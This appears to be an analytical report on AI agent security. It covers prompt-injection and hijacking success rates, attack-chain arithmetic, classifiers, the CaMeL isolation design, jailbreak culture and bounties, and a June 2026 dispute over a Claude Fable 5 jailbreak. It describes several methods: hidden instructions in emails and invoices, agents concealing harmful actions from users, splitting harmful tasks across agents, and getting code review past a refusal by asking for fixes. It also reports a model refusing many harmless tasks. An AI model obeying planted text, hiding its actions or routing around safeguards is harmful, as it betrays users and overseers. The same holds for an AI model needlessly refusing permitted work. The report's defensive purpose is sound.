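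CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. File theft succeeded less often than average, but one success would matter far more than getting the agent to send many harmless emails. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, and the consequences would be serious because the attacker could use the program to launch further attacks. A developer could therefore lower the average by stopping only the harmless emails, which would leave users almost as exposed as before.

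The harm also depends on whether the victim notices. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%.

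Hiding an attack matters more when the user could still undo its effects. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A user who noticed could still open the email, but might notice a completed bank transfer too late to reverse it.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers usually know less, but they can sometimes follow up on a first attempt, which the competition didn't allow.

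### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attacker emails an assistant instructions to send out a confidential file. With invented numbers, the steps might have these chances of success, each assuming that the earlier ones worked:

- The text reaches the model: 0.9
- The model follows it: 0.3
- The product allows the tool call: 0.8
- The data can leave: 0.5

The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

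0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.108

A tester who measured only how often the model followed the text would report 30%, nearly three times the end-to-end rate of about 11%. But an attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.108)^10 ≈ 68%

A developer could train the model to follow such text half as often, or the company could restrict outgoing connections so that data almost never gets out.

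| Change | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 68% |
| Model follows the text half as often (0.15) | 5.4% | 43% |
| Data rarely gets out (0.01) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Both | 0.1% | 1% |

Restricting the exit works better here only because it cuts the probability of one step fiftyfold, while the training halves the probability of another. The order of the steps doesn't affect the product of their probabilities. If training also achieved a fiftyfold cut, reducing the model's compliance from 0.3 to 0.006, the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts would also be about 2%.

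The case for restricting exits therefore depends on whether a company can make such a large cut more easily this way, and whether the cut will last. There is good reason to think so, because a rule that blocks every outside address works no matter how persuasively the attacker writes, whereas a model's resistance may depend on the attacker's wording.

Exits are easy to overlook, though. If an assistant has ten ways to contact outside systems and each has a 5% chance of containing a gap, the chance of at least one gap is about 40%. Blocking all connections and then permitting a few is much safer than closing routes as researchers report them, but each permitted route still needs checking. EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft service on the browser's list of permitted sites.

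### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 0.5 for the exit could mean that data gets out half the time at every company, or that half of all companies have an open exit and the other half have none. The average chance per attempt is 10.8% either way, but at least one of ten attempts would succeed at 68% of companies in the first case and 46% in the second. The second figure is lower because ten attempts would succeed at 91% of the companies with an open exit, but no number of attempts would succeed at the others.

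The same pattern appears in real tests. When CAISI repeated each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the tries had been independent, even an attack that worked one time in ten would have had a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The observed rate was lower, so some of the attacks must have had almost no chance against particular tasks.

VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, less than the 86% expected from just ten independent attempts at the single-attack rate. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the number of attempts.

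Attackers can also improve their attacks between attempts. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The 0.3 in the invented example therefore depends on both the model and the attacks tried on it so far. Defenders learn from attempts too, and a company that spots the first hostile email may block the other nine.

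The largest public test of this kind shows how effective a collection of strong attacks can be. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. The organisers then ran the best attacks against 19 models, most of which had been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attempt per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% after ten.

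The organisers had selected attacks that already worked, so these figures don't show that a newcomer could break almost any agent in ten attempts. The tools were simulated, and any breach of policy counted as a success, even just producing forbidden text. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, are also long outdated. But attackers share what works, so a defender should assume that some of them start with a collection like this one.

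Attacks also transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues took a selection of successful attacks from the competition they analysed and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A company that switches to a cheaper, less resistant model could therefore expose itself to attacks built for a more resistant one.

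### Old attacks and newer models

Fixed tests soon become too easy. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. Stronger attacks in the same paper succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.

Developers' own results have also improved. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's tests found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. It adds that the probability of a real breach also depends on what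 the agent can do and how many attacks it faces.

This is real progress, and it weakens the claim that models can't learn to resist planted instructions. It is still risky to assume that 0% attack success in 129 scenarios means no attack will work, since an attacker needs only one scenario that the testers left out. Existing benchmarks also leave out some kinds of attack. *Blocking at the Boundary* compares them and notes that one distinguishes partial from end-to-end success but delivers each attacker's goal in a single injection. A model could do well on that benchmark and still be vulnerable to an attacker who spreads the goal over several harmless-looking steps.

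### What classifiers stop and what they cost

Classifiers catch some of what training misses. The most thoroughly tested are Anthropic's, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used it to generate training examples, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. That version refused 0.38% of real traffic and used about 23% more computing power.

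In the previous generation of the system, each classifier checked only half the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit this by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless without the request. The new version checks both together. A first check that needs very little computing uses signals from inside the model as it writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It also used about a twenty-eighth as much computing as the previous generation.

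Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get the system to give detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, testers would expect to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The count alone is only modest evidence that the new system is harder to break. Bounty hunters had also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme eventually found some with automated tools and a lot of work. The evidence that the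 classifiers now need less compute is much stronger.

Classifiers and similar safeguards can also protect agents from planted instructions. In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 2.0% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. On this test, the older model with improved safeguards was therefore safer than the newer one without any.

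### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, accepts that a model may believe what it reads and limits what can happen as a result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps.
2. A second model reads emails, files and web pages, but can't use any tools.
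3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before each tool call.

Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to pay an invoice that contains hidden instructions. The planning model has never seen the invoice, so the hidden text can't add a step that emails price lists to a stranger. But the agent has to take the account number from the invoice, and the hidden text may have changed it. To stop that, the company needs a rule, such as requiring approval for any account number that came from outside. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that such rules can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the plan.

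*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with task performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The newer *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in performance when it tested teams of agents in which one agent divides the work among others. On 112 demanding professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, and stronger models seem to be better at that.

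Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining successes all had the same cause. In a demonstration, the researchers asked a team of individually secure agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

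The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. None of the 949 attack attempts on each model then succeeded, and usefulness on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL, however, mostly benefited older models. Without it, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 would have given up some usefulness for no measurable protection on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the attacks were fixed in advance, and that in competitions, people who adapt their attacks have broken every leading model tested. CaMeL is worth the lost usefulness mainly to a company that expects such attackers and could be seriously harmed by them.

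Relying on the model for defence can also block legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no planted attack. The researchers suspect that the model associated the well-known test environment with attacks, so its refusal rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

These losses aren't directly comparable with the classifiers' 0.05%. Most of the traffic in Anthropic's trial was presumably ordinary conversation, nowhere near a forbidden subject. A biologist would probably be refused far more often than one time in 2,000. The CaMeL figures come from difficult tasks that use tools, and CaMeL's effect on simple requests may be small.

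### Confining agents that browse the web

Web agents are harder to protect in this way, because they often can't plan the next click without seeing the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write branches for different situations in advance, while a separate model looks at the screen. Other designs hide or restrict the parts of a page that strangers can write. In the test where attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 17% of the time, a written warning to the agent reduced the rate to 8%, and masking strangers' text reduced it to zero. The agent still completed its simple tasks.

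*Prismata* (2026) reports that confining a web agent cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent also completed 23.0% of its users' tasks while under attack, up from 4.5%, because it spent less time following the attacker's instructions. That completion rate is still poor, and lower than its rate without an attack.

A tester can check a limit on an agent's actions without fooling a model. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a sandbox for browser agents. Its developers assumed that the attacker had already taken full control, so they wrote a script that directly performed the actions needed to create a GitLab access token. The sandbox blocked all 12 attempts. In the invented chain, this means setting the model's compliance to 1 and measuring the rest of the chain. Twelve attempts at one goal are a small sample, but unlike a test of a model's resistance, the result won't go out of date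 when someone finds a more persuasive wording.

Limits on an agent's permissions can reduce the damage from an attack even when they don't make the attack less likely. An agent that needs approval for payments above $500 can lose at most $500 on each fraudulent invoice it pays without approval.

### When the answer is the dangerous product

Limits on tools and connections don't help when the attacker is the user and wants only text. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the answer arrives as an ordinary chat reply, and the developer can't block chat replies altogether. The attacker must still find materials, make the weapon and use it, but those steps are outside the developer's control. The developer can act only on the early part of the chain, through training, classifiers and decisions about who gets access.

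A small improvement in the model or its classifiers therefore matters much more here than in an office assistant, because it may be the last thing the developer can do to prevent the harm. So it makes sense for Anthropic to focus its classifiers on weapons and to accept some refusals of harmless questions.

Controlling access is the main alternative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model for security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. This spares approved researchers many refusals, but a stolen Mythos account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak.

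An agent that can attack computers can act on its own answers, so it needs both kinds of protection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used new training to make the model harder to jailbreak, and also isolated it more strictly and monitored everything it did inside the company.

### Small flaws in combination

The chain arithmetic applies to one known route, but a real system contains many possible ones. A company with 20 unfixed minor flaws has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider. Most combinations will be useless to an attacker, but a few could let an outsider steal data.

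Security teams have usually had to ignore most of these combinations because a skilled person would need too long to check them. AI lowers the cost of checking. The fastest successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened test network used about $50 of computing. Checking one pair of flaws would probably cost far less than that entire attack, but even at $50 per pair, checking all 190 would cost $9,500, which many criminals could afford.

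Defenders can run the same search, with the advantage of already having the list of known flaws, the source code and permission to test. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, while defenders have to find it first and then finish the repair. The list of flaws also changes whenever someone connects a new tool to an agent.

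## How publicity affects what is tested, paid for and fixed

Few people will hear about a security team that checked 190 pairs of minor flaws and repaired the one that mattered. A jailbreak is much easier to publicize. Anyone with an account can try one in a few minutes, the result fits in a screenshot, and no one has to be harmed. Ashley Beauchamp embarrassed DPD in front of a large audience with a few typed requests to its chatbot, made without the company's permission.

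To demonstrate an attack chain, a tester has to steal something or show that they could. Breaking into a stranger's mailbox is a crime, so testers need the owner's permission or a realistic copy to attack. For an agent, the copy may need synthetic websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) say this takes a huge amount of engineering, and they expect much of the research on agents to use oversimplified attacks instead.

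Attack chains also become public late. Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, so readers could not try it. A jailbreak posted on social media may still work when people see it, so they can repeat it, vary it and post their own versions.

Security companies can partly make up for this by giving their chains memorable names, such as EchoLeak and ReLeak, and the coverage presumably helps them find customers. A chain that sounds like a crime also makes a better news story, which may be why one headline about ReLeak referred to hackers when the only attackers were researchers. A hobbyist working alone would find it much harder to make a chain famous than a company with a press office would.

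### What hobbyists and researchers get from jailbreaks

One of the best-known jailbreakers uses the name Pliny the Liberator and publishes ways past the safeguards of leading models. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and collaborator John V, presents this work as a mission of "liberation". Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of the same interview, gives Pliny's reasons as freedom of information and transparency, at a time when models are becoming "exocortices" (extensions of the mind) for billions of people. On that view, a company that trains a model to refuse restricts what its users can think with.

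Pliny also regards guardrails as "security theater", and argues that they make models less capable without stopping anyone serious, because open models are close behind closed ones. In Pliny's view, real security comes from work on the system around the model, and real safety comes from work in the physical world.

Money doesn't seem to be the main attraction for Pliny and John V. According to Latent Space's notes accompanying the interview, they have turned down corporate work, and Pliny did not compete for a $30,000 bounty offered for beating Anthropic's safeguards. Pliny complained about interface bugs, faulty judging, rules that changed during the contest, and Anthropic's refusal to make the data public. BT6, the 28-member hacker group that Pliny leads, isn't interested in projects whose data it can't publish. An online community of 40,000 members that John V co-founded also gives the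 results a large audience.

Pliny's claim about open models is weaker than the one about the system around the model. By AISI's figures, open models trail the best closed ones by about seven months at attacking a small test network. A safeguard that delays attackers that long has practical value because it gives defenders time to use the same model to find and repair flaws. Critics of jailbreak culture agree with Pliny about the surrounding system, so it would be unfair to hold jailbreakers alone responsible for the attention that models get.

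Some academic research begins with posts like Pliny's. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of hostile prompts for testing models. One became interested after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another had watched anonymous forum users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and turned their posts into research data. Others came to the subject through a competition, the EU's AI Act or earlier technical work.

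Academic rewards encourage researchers to work on automated jailbreaks. One interviewee with a background in machine learning disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". An algorithm that searches for a string of characters to defeat a model makes a better paper than a jailbreak written by hand. But attackers usually want whatever takes the least effort and money. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than these machine-made strings, despite the attention researchers have given the strings, so in this respect hobbyists' work is more realistic than the academic work.

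A success rate is also convenient to publish, because it reduces thousands of conversations to one number that readers can compare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported a success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that graded the answers.

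Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by giving eight automated graders the same answers from two old models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under attack. They also had one person label the 1,040 answers to one of the attacks. By the human labels, that attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a gap too small to show that either model was safer. One grader gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, so a paper that used it could have called Llama 3 the safer model. Another gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, which would have supported the opposite conclusion.

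The second grader had mostly counted refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The first had missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews, but its gap could easily be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. The human labels came from a single person, so they aren't definitive either. Still, a success rate may reflect the grader's mistakes rather than the model's behavior, so it helps to know how the testers graded the answers before repeating one.

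### Is testing really skewed towards jailbreaks?

Several critics think that red teams spend too much time on the model and too little on what people connect to it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, and shouldn't be a search for "gotcha" failures in a finished product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for overlooking easier routes to the same harm and for imagining attackers without evidence about real ones. Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI think that conference papers on red teaming, taken together, don't address the right problems.

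These criticisms are opinions. Wang and colleagues label theirs as opinion, and the other two rest largely on a comparison with how cybersecurity teams work. The critics know the field, so their opinions deserve some weight, but their agreement doesn't measure how testers spend their time.

Wang and colleagues cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested a model without considering where people would use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 dataset makers, 19 of whom tested single messages rather than longer conversations. Single-message tests would miss the kind of gradual failure that the Canadian lawsuit against OpenAI alleges.

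But the interviews can't show that researchers neglect attack chains, because the study excluded datasets about security exploits. It also invited people in order of popularity, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars or citations. The 19 interviewees are therefore better evidence about which datasets become popular than about everything researchers do.

A different search produced nearly the opposite result. Among the papers on attacks in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), injection is the most common main subject, with 30 papers, followed by 18 on manipulating agents, for example by getting them to misuse their tools. Only nine are about jailbreaks. Someone who read only these papers might think that researchers were neglecting jailbreaks.

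*SoK*, a September 2026 survey of jailbreaking by Mia and colleagues, catalogues 116 attacks and 63 defences. It can't be used to compare the amount of work on jailbreaks and on attack chains, because it leaves out injections that redirect an agent without breaking a safety rule. One defence can work against many attacks, so the larger number of attacks doesn't necessarily mean that researchers find it more rewarding to break a model than to protect one.

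Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on two small models working as agents, and looked at the agents' plans, memory and tool use as well as their final answers. A defence could filter out a harmful answer but leave an unsafe plan or tool call in place. A screenshot of the polite final answer would then make the agent look safe. Screenshots can also exaggerate a problem, as one of DPD's bot did when it made a harmless failure look alarming.

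Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, is an example of testing that starts from the consequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to decide first what harm could follow from a product, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team found two flaws that typing prompts alone would have missed. In one operation, it got a product to reveal its internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script using them, and ran the script to take private user data. The other flaw did not involve the model. A video application used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file to reach the company's internal systems.

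Even Microsoft's red team, which worked mainly on application security in 2021, has since tested more and more for harmful output. Four of the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe concern what a model said, drew or could persuade people to do, and one concerns an ordinary software flaw. They chose the cases to illustrate their lessons, so we can't infer from the ratio how the team divides its time. The shift towards content isn't necessarily a mistake. Two of the four content cases involve no attacker. One concerns a user in distress, and the other a picture generator that might depict bosses as men and secretaries as women. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, and few jailbreakers would look for such accidents.

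The evidence therefore supports a narrower complaint than the critics make. Both areas are actively studied, but people who describe their work as red teaming language models mostly study single exchanges, while people who describe it as agent security mostly study injections and misused tools. This division matters when a company buys a red-team assessment of an office assistant and gets only tests of single exchanges. The company would then know how often the tests got the assistant to answer forbidden questions, but not whether a stranger's email could make it empty a mailbox.

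Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, since demonstrating one full attack chain may take longer than several jailbreak studies. Equal numbers of the two kinds of paper wouldn't be the right goal either. For help with biological weapons, the model's answer is itself the dangerous product, so most of the testing should focus on the model.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used the term "security theater" for the way companies and regulators present red teaming as a cure for every possible risk. Pliny uses the same term for the safeguards. The later counts support the paper's concern at least in part, because "we red-teamed it" can describe such different work.

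### What companies pay for

Companies can pay researchers for findings that are less likely to attract publicity than a striking screenshot. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It pays for attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it cause harm or leak sensitive information. It also pays for ways to evade account bans or get past controls on automated use. People are unlikely to share a screenshot of an evaded ban, but ban evasion matters because it lets a criminal make as many attempts as they like.

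OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty programme, giving as examples those that make a model use rude language or give information easily found with a search engine. Excluding the second kind in effect sets a test of whether a jailbreak gives users a capability they lacked. DPD's swearing chatbot would have earned no reward under these rules, while EchoLeak is close to an ideal submission.

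Two of the conditions could exclude findings that matter. One is that a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time, which spares OpenAI from investigating flukes. But an attacker can send many emails, so an attack that usually fails can still be useful to a criminal. As models get better at resisting planted instructions, more of the remaining attacks may fall below the threshold.

The other condition applies to flaws outside the listed categories, which OpenAI may reward case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete repair. This favors reports the company can act on, but the most serious weaknesses may have no discrete repair, such as a model's tendency to treat an email as a command. Researchers who want a reward would therefore do better to look for small, self-contained flaws. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, a slow, difficult fix is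 a reason to raise a flaw's rating.

Researchers can still earn money for jailbreaks elsewhere. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, which researchers must apply to join. Past campaigns covered biological content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. 0din buys techniques that work across several companies' models, if the models' answers are good enough. Microsoft's bug bar assigns severities to prompt injections but not to harmful content.

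Keeping biological jailbreaks private makes sense, because publishing one could give someone the dangerous answer. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the judging, which was one of Pliny's complaints about Anthropic's contest. It will also keep away people who insist on open data, including some of the most skilled jailbreakers. A company could meet part of the objection by publishing how it judged each entry, how many people took part and how many succeeded, while withholding the prompts and answers.

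Bounties affect only people who want what a company offers. Pliny's followers get their reward from each other, and although OpenAI excludes rude language from its bounty, a rude chatbot is no less popular on social media as a result.

### Does publicity get flaws fixed?

People who defend public jailbreaking say it exposes false claims about safety, gives warning of attacks before criminals use them, and forces companies to act.

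There is good evidence that public jailbreaks help check companies' claims about their safeguards. In the Amsterdam case, screenshots contradicted what xAI had told the court about Grok's safeguards. Companies have to be more careful about what they claim when anyone can check it in an evening. Independent testers inside government provide a similar check. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at AISI, reported that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested. The models have changed in the year since, but a developer who claimed at the time to have solved the problem would have been wrong.

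The case for early warning is more doubtful. According to Latent Space, Pliny described a method in which one jailbroken model directs several others, each with a harmless-looking piece of the task, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude in this way. The prediction is impressive if Latent Space describes it accurately, but judging the value of such warnings also requires knowing how many of Pliny's other predictions failed. The warning also didn't prevent the attack. Developers may have missed it among thousands of posts about models saying rude things. If so, jailbreak culture does harm by making serious warnings harder to notice, even if every post is harmless.

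It is hardest to establish whether publicity forces fixes. DPD switched off its chatbot's AI after Beauchamp's post, whereas Microsoft took about four months to finish repairing EchoLeak after a private report. The difference in speed may reflect the work involved rather than the publicity, since DPD only had to turn something off and Microsoft had to repair a product that companies depended on. Microsoft also finished before the public knew about the flaw, as it did with all three ReLeak attacks. The researchers' intention to publish may have sped up Microsoft's work, in which case publicity would have helped without alerting criminals before the fix.

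A fair test would compare pairs of flaws that are equally serious and equally hard to fix, where only one became famous. Matching their CVSS scores wouldn't be enough, because severity is a poor guide to what attackers will do. The comparison would also have to account for the danger that publicity creates, which Anthropic's draft scale includes as discoverability, since a developer who fixes the famous flaw first may be responding to a higher risk.

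Faster repair of famous flaws would support the defenders of public jailbreaking, but it wouldn't refute the charge that publicity distorts priorities. To test that charge, researchers would have to check whether obscure flaws waited longer because engineers were busy with the famous ones. Publicity could speed up some repairs and delay others at the same company in the same week. The handful of AI cases with known dates can't settle either question.

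Some evidence suggests that developers don't choose what to protect mainly to avoid embarrassment. Davies reported that it took about five hours to jailbreak models for help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. If avoiding embarrassment were the main aim, offensive text would probably be harder to elicit. The time needed to jailbreak some models also rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work. So developers can improve a safeguard a great deal when they decide to, and they seem to have started with one of the most dangerous subjects. But biological weapons also get plenty of press and government attention, so public pressure may have contributed to that choice.

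The kind of jailbreak people publish may matter more than the amount of publicity. Wang and colleagues say models trained to resist single-message attacks remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. They also think the harder single-message attacks exploit isolated gaps, which developers can close quickly. A developer who fixes each viral prompt as it appears can therefore look very responsive without making the model much safer.

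Publicity can also change who gets to report a flaw. AI Frontiers says Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is more open than its channel for biological ones because of outside pressure after the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If that is right, a dispute over one reported jailbreak made it easier for researchers to report later hacking jailbreaks, but did much less for those with findings about pathogens.

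## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released the model at the centre of that dispute on June 9, 2026, in two forms, as it later did with the 5.2 versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so a jailbreak that fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would give any customer the hacking capabilities Anthropic had meant to keep from the public.

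The government knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the date several times and heard no objection. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI safeguards.

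### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Two separate jailbreak claims followed within days, and some commentators confused them. Pliny the Liberator made the public one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots on X and described a method using several AI agents that had supposedly produced useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published Fable 5's alleged system prompt.

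Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which does not switch off the separate classifiers. The claim that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 is plausible. When a classifier blocks a request, the product passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a screenshot of a conversation with Fable 5 could show an answer from Opus. But outsiders can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote the text, and only Anthropic has the logs. The system prompt is little evidence either way, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

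Amazon's researchers made the other claim privately. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for another reason. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. Amazon may not have started the tests on its own initiative. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

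*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on the widely read blog Schneier on Security, says that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" but does not assess what the bypass produced. 0din blamed the suspension on Pliny's post. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that reports from Amazon and another researcher alarmed the administration. But the detailed accounts all trace the suspension order to Amazon's call, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Pliny's post may have added to the alarm, but there is no good evidence that it caused the order.

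### From the order to the return

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and provided no further details. President Donald Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

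At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models used over the internet.

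Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Amazon's report is not public. The most detailed description comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

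Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses. Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass. Defenders repair code and test the repairs every day, and in her view a model that can't help with that is of little use to them.

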